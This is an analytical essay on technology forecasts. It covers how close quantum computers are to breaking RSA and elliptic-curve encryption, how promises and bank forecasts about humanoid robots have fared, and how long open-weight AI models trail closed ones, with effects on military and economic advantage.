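### What existing machines can do

Quantinuum's Helios has 98 ions. IonQ has built prototypes with 256, but The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Uses Investor Day to Detail Superion Roadmap* notes that the company had not disclosed the prototypes' error rates. Researchers have computed with up to about 500 atoms. They have also trapped 6,100 in one array but have not yet used it to compute. Google's Willow chip has 105 superconducting qubits. IBM's Condor had 1,121 in 2023, but the company has since preferred smaller chips with fewer errors.

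Quantum computers fall further short in reliability than in size. Quantinuum's best logical qubit fails about five times in a million rounds of error correction. IonQ assumes in its design that a whole block of 22 logical qubits fails about once in 100 billion rounds, a rate roughly 500,000 times lower.

A codebreaking machine must also compute with its logical qubits, which is harder than storing them. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a test of the main operations this requires. The test ran on Helios and used a code that holds two logical qubits in 20 ions. The protected operations did better than the unprotected ones, even with no runs discarded. Each logical qubit had about 46 errors per million rounds, with an uncertainty range of 20 to 108.

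In July IBM (2026) announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits with 468 T gates, a basic operation that machines combine to make Toffoli gates. Breaking an elliptic-curve key with 70 million Toffoli gates, at four T gates each, would take about 600,000 times as many T gates. In October Google tested another necessary step on Willow, preparing the "magic" states that a machine uses up to perform T gates. According to Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker*, Google's states reached 99.99% accuracy, or about one error in 10,000, and the machine kept only 8% of its attempts. Gidney's design needs about one error in 10 million at that stage.

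Some announcements make quantum computers sound closer to breaking encryption than they are. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the code could detect errors but not correct them, as in QuEra's earlier experiment with 48 logical qubits.

### Scoring the older forecasts

In 2015 the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. With less than a month of 2026 left, no such machine is known. The first forecast will probably have a Brier score of about 0.02, which is good, though a forecast of 1% would have scored even better.

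The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in a 2019 report that it would be highly unexpected for anyone to build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within a decade. That period has more than two years left, and the forecast looks likely to hold. The Academies gave no probability, so their forecast can't be assigned a Brier score.

Scores like these are valid only if nobody has built a machine in secret. That is very likely true today, given how far the public machines are from the goal, but it will become harder to check. Babbush and colleagues expect companies to reveal less as they get closer to the goal, and suggest that the first sign of success might be stolen cryptocurrency.

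Sevilla and Riedel made the most detailed of the early forecasts in 2020. They collected the record numbers of qubits and the record error rates of superconducting machines since 2007, assumed that both would keep improving exponentially, and combined them in an index called generalized logical qubits. The index equals the number of physical qubits divided by

[4 × log(√10 × p/p_L) / log(p_th/p) + 1]²

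where p is the error rate for operations on two qubits, p_th is the error-correction threshold of 1%, and p_L is the target of one logical error in 10¹⁸.

According to Google's specifications, the Willow chip it used to test error correction has 105 qubits and a 0.33% error rate. With those figures, the first logarithm (base 10) is 16.0 and the second is 0.48. The expression in brackets is 134 and its square is about 18,000, so the chip has 105/18,000, or about 0.006, generalized logical qubits. A second Willow chip, which Google tuned for a sampling task, had a 0.14% error rate, which gives about 0.019 generalized logical qubits.

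Sevilla and Riedel gave less than a 5% chance that a superconducting machine would reach one generalized logical qubit before 2026. By that measure they were right by a wide margin. But they also described the milestone as proof-of-concept fault tolerance, and in 2024 Google used its Willow chip to show a logical qubit that became more reliable as it grew. The forecast could be judged wrong if that result counts as the proof of concept, although Google had protected stored information without running a fault-tolerant computation.

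The index also does not reflect what was new about Willow, an error-correction chip. By this measure, Willow was no advance on the best machine in the 2019 data, which already scored 0.0063.

Their second forecast, a less than 5% chance of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039, has held up less well. Their target was 4,100 generalized logical qubits. At an error rate of 0.1%, their formula converts this into about 16 million physical qubits, close to the 2019 estimate of 20 million. Gidney's current estimate is fewer than a million on the same kind of grid, which removes about four doublings. If the number of qubits doubles every one to 2.5 years, the date moves forward by four to ten years. Their median would move from 2050 to the early or mid-2040s, and their 5% date from 2039 to somewhere between 2029 and 2035. This is only a rough correction, since their model also includes improving error rates,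 but 2039 should no longer be quoted as a safe date.

### Company roadmaps

Quantum Brief lists 50 milestones from 21 companies, which have delivered 27 and missed two, with 21 still to come. This record overstates how well companies keep their promises, because several of the successes weren't forecasts. They were first listed on the day the company announced the finished product, as with Atom Computing's array of 1,180 qubits.

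Companies' promises have a more mixed record. In 2020 IBM published a roadmap to chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and it built all three. Rigetti, a smaller company, said in August 2018 that it would have 128 qubits within a year, but its largest machine in early 2022 had 80. IBM's record shows that a good company can predict how many qubits it will put on a chip. It is little evidence about the qubits' reliability, which the roadmap's headline numbers did not cover.

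The current promises are bolder. IonQ plans 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 and 20,000 in 2028, and *What quantum computer to buy?* (2026) reports that the company aims for 2 million by 2030. Going from 256 qubits to 20,000 in two years would require doubling the number about every four months. In *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures*, IonQ admits that no existing machine can run its attack but presents its estimate as consistent with its plans for 2028. The blog post on IonQ's estimate finds a gap between the estimate and the roadmap, which promises a logical error rate below one in 10 million for 2028, while the attack needs memory about 10,000 times more reliable.

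IBM plans to build a machine called Starling in 2029, with 200 logical qubits that can perform 100 million operations. Even if it arrives on time, it will have about a sixth of the logical qubits that Google's attack on elliptic curves requires. IBM's next target, 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations in 2033, would probably be enough for the attack. Amazon's cloud division and QuEra, which builds its machines from atoms, have also announced a plan to reach fault tolerance in about two years, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*.

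DARPA may soon provide better evidence than any company. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is assessing whether any design could become a useful machine by 2033. IBM and Atom Computing have reached the third stage, in which independent experts test the hardware and engineering plans. *IBM a step closer to building a fault-tolerant quantum computer* (Gibson, 2026) describes this for IBM.

### What surveyed experts expect

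Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body funded by government and the financial industry, has regularly published a survey of quantum experts. Each expert gives a probability range for whether someone will build a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours, and the organisers average the tops and bottoms separately.

The upper average for the next ten years was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. In the next survey, the upper average was 34% and the lower average was 19% (Mosca and Piani (2024), *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*). The averages then rose to 49% and 28% in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani (2025)), which gives a range of 51 to 70% for the next 15 years.

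The ten-year window also moves forward by a year with each survey, so the figure would rise slightly even if nobody changed their mind, but not by 15 points in a single year. Gidney's estimate and progress in error correction probably explain some of the jump. The rest could come from a change in who answered. The number of respondents fell from 32 to 26, and the average would rise if six people who had given low probabilities dropped out.

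Mosca runs evolutionQ, a company that helps organisations defend against quantum attacks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The respondents don't work for him, but many work on quantum computing and may be optimistic about their field. Nobody can check the calibration of their ten-year forecasts until 2029, when the first survey's window closes. All the published surveys predate the 2026 estimates.

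### How long the gap may take to close

Going from 98 ions to 19,397 requires a 198-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. That would take about eight years at one doubling a year, or 19 years at one every 2.5 years. Quantinuum went from 10 ions in 2020 to 98 in late 2025, doubling about every year and a half. At that pace it would reach the required 19,397 around 2038.

| Existing machine | Machine needed for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Doublings | Date at one per year | Date at one per 2.5 years |
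|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 ions (Quantinuum) | 19,397 ions | 7.6 | 2034 | About 2046 |
| 256 ions (IonQ prototypes) | 19,397 ions | 6.2 | 2033 | 2042 |
| About 500 atoms | 26,000 atoms | 5.7 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 105 superconducting qubits (Google) | 500,000 superconducting qubits | 12.2 | 2039 | 2057 |

All these dates are later than the company roadmaps imply. They could still be too late, because the number of qubits needed to break a key may keep falling. If researchers found a way to attack the same key with 5,000 ions, two fewer doublings would be needed and the dates would be two to five years earlier. The dates could also be too early, because a machine with enough qubits is useless if its error rate rises as it grows or if it can't run for weeks without a break.

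Babbush and colleagues reject this kind of calculation. They compare quantum computing to the early car industry, when steam, electric and petrol engines were still competing. In their view, progress comes in jumps, as when a team gets its error rate below the threshold or learns to link several modules. A company could be stuck for years on its last major technical problem, but might expand very quickly if it solved it.

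*Brace for impact* (2025) proposes tracking progress by the size of the elliptic-curve keys that quantum computers can break, from 6 to 256 bits. Babbush and colleagues also doubt that this would give useful warning. They argue that little time may pass between breaking a 32-bit key and a 256-bit one, because a machine that can break the smaller key may already have overcome the main obstacles. By then it could be too late to start replacing encryption.

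The doubling calculation is still a useful check on roadmaps because it shows how much a company would have to speed up. But tests of components will be more informative than qubit counts. One of IonQ's memory blocks needs 207 ions, so in principle it would fit on a 256-ion machine, although the company designed its later 10,000-ion model for this scheme. If a complete block ran for days at close to the assumed error rate, 2028 would look much less far-fetched. IonQ's 2028 date is almost certainly wrong if the company can't show this by the end of 2027.

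A codebreaking machine therefore looks unlikely before 2030 but quite possible in the 2030s. Gidney doesn't expect one by 2030 either, but he supports phasing out vulnerable encryption after that year because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

### The sceptics' case

Some critics believe that large quantum computers will never work. In 2018 the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued that a machine with 1,000 qubits would have about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes, far more than anyone could control. But engineers only have to control the qubits and the operations on them, whose number grows far more slowly. Error correction also turns small continuous drifts into distinct errors that the machine can find and undo.

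A more serious objection comes from the mathematician Gil Kalai, who expects errors in neighbouring qubits to be linked in ways that keep error correction from working well. Recent experiments count against the strongest version of this claim. If linked errors dominated at small sizes, Quantinuum could not have cut its error rate about twelvefold each time it moved to a larger code.

Linked errors could still become a problem. When Google tested a simpler kind of code on Willow, it found bursts of errors that hit many qubits together about once an hour. One run of Gidney's attack lasts 12 hours, so a machine with bursts that frequent would almost never finish. Google's engineers may be able to remove the cause, as they did with an earlier and more frequent kind of burst. But small experiments can't rule out other rare faults that appear only in large machines running for a long time.

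Other critics point out that quantum computers have made almost no progress at factoring. Researchers factored 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, and the few larger numbers since then have mostly relied on shortcuts that don't work for real encryption keys. Even 15 was unusually easy, because its pattern of remainders repeats after at most four steps, so most of the calculation can be skipped. Supporters can fairly answer that factoring a slightly larger number is a poor goal for a machine without full error correction. But that means the public may see no progress in factoring until shortly before a machine can break real keys, so both optimists and pessimists can hold their positions for years.

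Another objection is that if large machines take until the 2040s, investors may lose patience before then unless smaller machines can earn money.

### Uses other than codebreaking

Quantum computers can already do some calculations that ordinary computers can't match. In one, IBM used 70 logical qubits to produce samples from a complicated random pattern. The samples have no practical use, but producing them took about 15 minutes, and IBM says the leading methods on ordinary computers would need an infeasible amount of time. The researchers could also put a lower limit on how accurate the result was, a point on which earlier demonstrations were weak.

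The claimed advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones sometimes turns out to be smaller than first announced. When Google announced its sampling result in 2019, it said that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match it. IBM soon estimated 2.5 days. More recent claims involve tasks closer to real scientific problems. In 2025 D-Wave reported simulations of magnetic materials that ordinary computers could not match, and Google reported a physics calculation that ran 13,000 times faster than on a leading supercomputer. Neither result has yet led to a product that customers buy for its economic value.

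Chemistry is the most promising application. A standard test case is FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. Understanding it better might help chemists make fertiliser with less energy. Babbush and colleagues show that the number of Toffoli gates needed to calculate FeMoco's lowest energy has fallen sharply over the past decade, much as the resources needed to break RSA have. But the calculation would still need a large error-corrected machine, and chemists would then have to turn the result into a working industrial process.

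Quantum computers could solve simpler scientific problems before they can break codes. IonQ's engineers estimate that about 10,000 ions, roughly half the number needed for codebreaking, could simulate a standard model of a magnet with 100 sites. IBM's Starling would have more than the 100 or so logical qubits that Troyer and colleagues consider enough for useful work, but with a limit of 100 million operations, it would be about 100 times less reliable than they require.

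Searching and optimisation, which companies often mention, look much less promising. The best general quantum search method reduces the number of steps to about its square root, but those steps have to happen one after another. Finding a 128-bit secret key this way takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take more than 580,000 years even at one step per microsecond. A company with a smaller problem could often solve it sooner by running thousands of cheap ordinary processors in parallel.

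Physicists and some chemists will therefore probably benefit before codebreakers do, and most businesses will have to wait for new algorithms. Governments have reason to keep funding quantum computers even if no commercial customers appear, because a machine that can decrypt a rival's messages could be worth its cost to them.

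## How forecasts of humanoid robots have fared, and what they say now

Companies that build humanoid robots have promised too much too soon, while banks have kept raising their market forecasts. Both are possible because a company can ship thousands of robots that do hardly any useful work. The main dispute now is when the robots will earn back their cost, which depends on their manual dexterity, safety and price.

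### Tesla's promises

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, in August 2021 and has been giving dates for it ever since.

| Date of promise | Target | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Met in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production might start in 2023 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Sales to other companies, possibly by the end of 2025 | Missed |
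| July 2024 | Low production in 2025, high production "hopefully" in 2026 | Small batches only; high production now due in late 2027 |
| Early 2025 | 5,000 to 10,000 robots in 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Third version (V3) unveiled by the end of March | Missed; still no date |
| January 2026 | First production line running before the end of 2026 | Met by October |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

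Tesla kept two promises about first steps but missed those about quantities and customers. It was supposed to have thousands of robots at work by January 2026, but Musk told investors that month that Optimus was not in material use in Tesla's factories. He also wrote that month that early production would be "agonizingly slow" because almost every part was new (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, 2026).

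Output did rise during the year. The Information reported that Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. If Tesla has made 300 a week since mid-August, it has built close to 5,000, the low end of its 2025 target, about a year late. Tesla has not confirmed any such number. In its third-quarter report, it gave no output, orders or revenue for Optimus and left the space for production capacity blank, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu.

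Tesla keeps most of these robots in-house for testing, training and collecting data. The few in its factories work under supervision on tasks that engineers have programmed individually. Tesla doesn't plan to sell this version, because the commercial one has to pass stricter durability tests.

On an October call with investors, Musk said that Optimus's AI, mechanical design and reliability all still needed work, and that Tesla had to make sure a robot didn't wear out after a month. An engineer said the hand was one of the hardest parts. Reaching the planned 20,000 robots a week will take at least another year, as Lambert reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). At the annual meeting on 3 December, Musk again predicted useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics, *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). He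 gave no date for unveiling V3, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).

In April 2024, Tesla's robot sales to other companies were supposedly about 20 months away. They are now about 13 months away, so the wait has shortened by only seven months in 32 months. At that rate, customers would get their robots near the end of 2031. But two dates are too few to establish a trend, and Tesla now has a production line, which it lacked in 2024. It has also recovered from delays before. It aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 and reached that rate the following summer.

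Musk has strong reasons to be optimistic in public. He has said that Optimus will one day account for 80% of Tesla's value, and his 2025 pay package includes a goal of delivering a million robots. His boldest claim, which Phillips discusses in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (2026), is that a billion humanoids will outproduce all of humanity within a decade.

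### Why the banks keep raising their forecasts

Morgan Stanley doubled its 2026 forecast for China in January and nearly doubled it again in June, as Chen reports in *China’s robot rush* (2026). Goldman Sachs changed its global forecasts even more. Its 2026 and 2030 figures below come from 龙, in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, and its 2035 figures come from 金融界's *高盛：汽车将成为推动人形机器人扩张的主要行业之一* (2026). The Bank of America Institute's forecasts are the highest of the three.

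| Forecaster | Robots shipped in one year | Previous forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | China, 2026 | 14,000, then 28,000 | 50,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | China, 2030 | 262,000 | 446,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | World, 2026 | 51,000 | 75,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | World, 2030 | 256,000 | 890,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | World, 2035 | 1.38 million | 6.48 million |
| Bank of America | World, 2026 | | 90,000 |
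| Bank of America | World, 2030 | | 1.2 million |
| Bank of America | World, 2035 | | 10 million |

These revisions suggest that the earlier forecasts were too low, but nobody can confirm that until the robots ship. Morgan Stanley said it raised its forecast in June partly because more Chinese companies had announced plans for mass production by the end of the year. The forecast therefore relies partly on the kind of target that Tesla repeatedly missed. The bank expects full-sized humanoids to make up only 30% of the Chinese market in 2026. If that is a share of units, about 15,000 of the 50,000 robots would be large enough to replace an adult in most jobs.

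In 2022 Goldman Sachs predicted a humanoid robot market of at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years. It thought the market could reach $154 billion by 2035, but only if makers completely overcame the problems of design, technology, price, finding uses and winning public acceptance. Goldman Sachs (2024) raised the main forecast to $38 billion. Its latest forecast is $138 billion, about 90% of the 2022 best case, although most of those problems remain. Goldman expects companies to test the robots in industrial and commercial settings from 2027 to 2029, with large-scale use beginning between 2030 and 2035, according to 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026).

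To meet Goldman's forecasts, shipments would have to grow by about 86% a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 49% a year from 2030 to 2035. Brooks, the roboticist whose predictions about self-driving cars are discussed above, calls the 38% annual growth in Falcon 9 launches over eight years very high for a complex technology. Worldwide sales of electric cars grew faster, by some 80% a year, from roughly 8,000 in 2010 to about 3 million in 2020. But electric cars had generous subsidies and replaced a product that people already knew how to use, while buyers of humanoids still have to find out what to use the robots for.

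Some company leaders forecast far more robots than the banks do. Brooks cites one who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, whereas steady growth in line with Goldman's forecast would produce fewer than 2 million worldwide by then.

### Who buys humanoids today

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000, by the research firm Omdia, to 20,000, by Bank of America, probably in part because definitions of a humanoid differ. No full-year count for 2026 exists yet. The research firm Interact Analysis puts annual shipments at under 100,000. It finds that demand comes from small trials, subsidies and partnerships, and that few customers buy the robots because they are cheaper than workers (Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035*).

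Universities and laboratories are important customers. Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers, earned about three quarters of its humanoid revenue from research and education in the first nine months of 2025. Other robots greet visitors, perform at events or are rented by the day. A robot that entertains may be a good product, but these sales provide little evidence about whether humanoids can do warehouse work.

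Many other robots are used to produce training data. Several of the biggest orders the Chinese company UBTech won in 2025 came from data-collection centres backed by local governments. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks. This may be a sensible investment, but it means shipments could grow for years on the expectation that robots will become useful. If the training failed, many of these orders would stop at the same time.

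### How the robots learn

Developers use three main sources of training data and usually combine them.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot through a headset, gloves or hand controllers. Many times a second, the robot records its camera images, its joint positions and the operator's commands. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the images and joint positions. These data fit the robot exactly, but each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time to collect. Small mistakes can also build up. If the robot reaches slightly too far left, it may end up in a position that no operator showed it how to correct.

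Video is much cheaper to collect. Workers wear cameras while they fold clothes or assemble parts, and software estimates their hand movements and translates them into robot movements. The translation is imperfect because robot hands have different joints and proportions. Video also doesn't record how hard a person squeezes.

In simulation, thousands of virtual robots try a task in parallel, and a program rewards the attempts that go well. Developers vary the friction, weights and delays so that the robot can cope when the real world differs from the simulation. This has worked very well for walking and balance. It works less well for hands, because it is hard to simulate soft fingers pressing on cloth, cables or slippery packaging.

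### Brooks's objections

Brooks has been building humanoids since 1992, and he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He argues that developers are collecting the wrong data. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which detect pressure, stretching, vibration and the start of a slip. People with numb fingertips take several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they can still see it and move their fingers. Ordinary video contains no touch data, and most teleoperation systems record little of it. Brooks also argues, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

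Brooks also considers large walking robots unsafe near people. A biped stays upright by constantly shifting its weight, so it can release a lot of energy if it stumbles. He writes that the danger grows roughly with the cube of the robot's weight, but the cube of its height seems more accurate, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and carries eight times the energy at the same speed.

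The usual safety measure, a red button that cuts the power, can add to the danger because a balancing robot may then fall on somebody. Several makers have turned to lighter robots, which are safer but can't carry much or help a frail person out of bed, even though care for the elderly is one of the main arguments for giving robots a human shape.

Some of Brooks's criticisms go too far. He wrote in January 2026 that many humanoid companies' robots had done no practical work, couldn't get up after a fall and couldn't recharge themselves. By then Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, several Chinese robots could stand up unaided and one of UBTech's could change its own battery. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

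His prediction about hands is also hard to score. He allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so a supporter could defend the forecast against almost any advance. He expects makers to keep using "humanoid" for machines with wheels, grippers or three arms, much as the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. Goldman's forecast of 6.48 million could therefore come true with robots quite unlike those that companies now advertise.

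### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that sight may replace much of touch. Surgeons sewed tissue with the da Vinci surgical robot for more than 20 years although its controls gave them almost no sense of touch. They judged force by watching the tissue and thread move. This is a good argument that delicate work does not always need touch data, but the surgeons had a lifetime of experience with their own hands to help them interpret what they saw.

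Makers are also adding the missing sense of touch. In January 2026 the American company Figure showed a robot that emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run with no remote operator. The robot has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms, and in other demonstrations it picked out single pills and pushed a set dose from a syringe. These tasks require dexterity much closer to a human's than a simple pinch grip does. But the company chose which runs to show, and a successful demonstration doesn't reveal how often the robot fails or how well it works in an unfamiliar kitchen.

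Musk shares this doubt about demonstrations. In a mid-2026 call with investors, which AllMind transcribed, he said that the impressive robots on the internet were pre-programmed or remote controlled and that no humanoid could yet do generalized tasks. He thinks Optimus will be the first. He and Brooks agree about the present state of the technology, though they disagree sharply about its future. Some other makers are cautious too. At an industry event in late 2025, the head of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s, a good idea that arrived before the technology was ready.

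Humanoid robots' records of paid work are more informative than videos, but they are short. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina and had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. A full-time employee works more hours than that in a year. The robots' only task was placing parts in a fixture for welding. A Sawyer, a one-armed robot without legs from Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours when its factory in Oregon shut it down in 2025. Durable robots don't guarantee a profitable company, however, since Rethink had gone out of business in 2018.

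On present evidence, robots can learn a fixed task well enough to do it commercially. But nobody has shown that one robot can move between many jobs with little supervision, which the case for humanoids depends on.

### Whether a humanoid pays for itself

Goldman forecasts a market of $138 billion for 6.48 million robots in 2035, which implies an average price of about $21,300. The bank puts the payback period, the time a robot needs to earn back its price, at 1.6 years. The buyer must therefore save about $13,300 a year ($21,300/1.6) after running costs. With the same saving, a robot bought at the 2025 price of $41,800 would take 3.1 years to earn back its price.

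These figures are attractive, but they depend heavily on how fast the robot works. The annual saving is the value of the work minus the cost of electricity, repairs and supervision. If the robot works at half a person's pace, the value halves while most of the costs stay the same. The next table starts from Goldman's saving of $13,300 at full pace and gives the saving at half pace for three possible levels of running costs.

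| Running costs per year | Value of work at full pace | Saving at half pace | Payback at $21,300 | Payback at $41,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13,300 | $6,650 | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| $5,000 | $18,300 | $4,150 | 5.1 years | 10.1 years |
| $10,000 | $23,300 | $1,650 | 12.9 years | 25.3 years |

With running costs of $5,000, a robot that lasts five years would not quite pay for itself even at the lower price. A slow robot can compensate by working two shifts, but then it needs more charging and wears out sooner. Even Goldman's payback period of 1.6 years would require more than 3,000 hours of work on a single shift, well over twice the hours Figure reported from BMW.

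Supervision could be just as expensive. A technician who costs $60,000 a year and looks after ten robots adds $6,000 to the annual cost of each. If Goldman's saving doesn't already account for this, it falls to $7,300 and the payback period rises to 2.9 years.

The calculation also depends on wages. A saving of $13,300 is close to a Chinese factory worker's annual pay but far below the cost of an American one. A robot that fully replaced an American warehouse worker could pay for itself within a year, even at the 2025 price. Companies in rich countries therefore have more to gain from humanoids, although Goldman expects China to account for just over half of shipments in 2035 and to use 77% of its own output.

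The assumed price of $21,300 may be too low. Goldman estimates that each robot will need chips worth $3,000 to $6,000 (14 to 28% of that price) or more. The rest has to cover motors, gears, batteries, hands, assembly and the maker's profit. Musk says Optimus has about 10,000 parts and no existing supply chain. Chinese companies already sell small humanoids for less than $21,300, but a strong, durable robot with good hands would be harder to sell at that price.

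Goldman's estimates of demand also depend on assumptions about adoption. *Humanoid Robot*, the bank's 2024 report by Du, Isayama and colleagues, calculated that the world would need 1.1 million to 3.5 million humanoids if they replaced 5 to 15% of workers in car making and dangerous jobs. The result follows almost directly from the percentage the analysts chose. In its latest report, Goldman names warehouses as the first big market and estimates that automation could save Amazon about $72 billion by 2030. But Amazon already has more than a million robots of other kinds, and savings from those don't show that it needs humanoids.

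Banks benefit from excitement about a new industry because they earn fees when its companies sell shares and when clients trade them. Goldman sent its forecast to clients with a list of companies that might gain. Agreement among several banks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly when they all draw on the same companies' production plans. The forecasts may still be right, and Goldman's first one was cautious.

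### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Makers should report how many hours their robots spend on paid work for outside customers with nobody controlling or watching them, and how much the robots get done compared with a person. Those hours would be a much more useful measure than shipments. If Goldman is right that a testing phase will end in 2029, some customers should by then have fleets that work thousands of hours per robot each year at close to human speed.

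Makers should also publish how often people have to step in. If a robot repeats a one-minute task and succeeds 99% of the time, it will fail about every 100 minutes. If each failure takes a person five minutes to fix, one technician can look after at most 20 robots. At 99.9%, failures come about 17 hours apart, and the technician could in theory look after 200. A viewer couldn't tell these two robots apart from a video, but the difference could decide whether a customer makes money. Help from remote operators has to count as an intervention, because otherwise makers could leave that labour out of their figures.

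Researchers could test Brooks's argument about touch by training the same robot with and without data from its touch sensors, then having both versions pick small objects out of a bag, fasten buttons and plug in cables in places they had never seen. If the version without touch did nearly as well, Brooks would be wrong about the need for touch data. If it did much worse, makers who rely on video would have to collect much of their data again. His safety argument would fail if regulators certified a full-sized walking robot to work beside people without a barrier and it built up a good safety record over several years.

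Repeat orders would be the best evidence that the robots make money for their buyers. A company may buy ten robots out of curiosity or to please its investors, but it will seldom buy a thousand more if the first ten lost money. The orders should come from customers that don't own part of the maker, don't receive a subsidy for the purchase and don't want the robots mainly for collecting data. If shipments pass Goldman's forecast of 890,000 in 2030 but only a small share go to such customers, Brooks's doubts about the robots may still be justified.

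## How soon a capability turns into military or economic advantage

The three views disagree mainly about time: how long the first country to get a technology stays ahead, and whether it can use its lead before rivals copy the technology or find a defence. Count the months from the moment the leader has the capability. Let D be the time the leader needs to put it to use, L the follower's lag in getting the same capability, F the time the follower then needs to put it to use, and C the time until the follower has a countermeasure. The leader has the advantage to itself for

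min(L + F, C) − D

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. Suppose both countries need 24 months to adopt a technology and the follower gets it six months late. The leader then has a six-month advantage. If the follower needs only 12 months to adopt it, the result is 18 − 24 = −6, so the follower benefits six months before the inventor does. A countermeasure that is ready after 20 months would also leave the leader with nothing.

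People who expect a few technologies to decide the rivalry assume that L is large, while those who stress adoption care more about the difference between F and D. Superintelligence would matter most if it cut D to days or weeks.

### How far followers trail in AI

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give the best public measure of L for AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes a model's score on a general index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. These numbers depend on the day of measurement, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

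Averages over a longer period are slightly higher. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can, which amounts to a lag of 4.4 months. It also estimates that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap has been closing.

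Followers are further behind in hacking, the skill with the most direct military use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag using short tasks and a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives six to seven months for October.

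The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to well-known tests. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. But a rival's best model may be better than the best open one, since Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. A rival could also eliminate the lag by stealing a model's weights.

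A country with an equally good model may still be able to run far fewer copies of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in a little over two years, because a sevenfold gap is about 2.8 doublings. The United States' lead in quantity is therefore several times longer than its lead in quality. The lead in quantity matters most for work that improves with more copies, such as automated research or searching millions of lines of code for flaws.

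### From faster coding to economic growth

Programmers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than almost anyone else, so software shows how much of a gain in capability reaches the final product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. The developers had unlimited access to commercial AI tools.

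They reached the target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing with experience. The gain was large in newer projects and barely present in old ones. Each reviewer had twice as many changes to handle, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so quality does not seem to have collapsed. He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because few companies are so keen on AI or provide it so generously.

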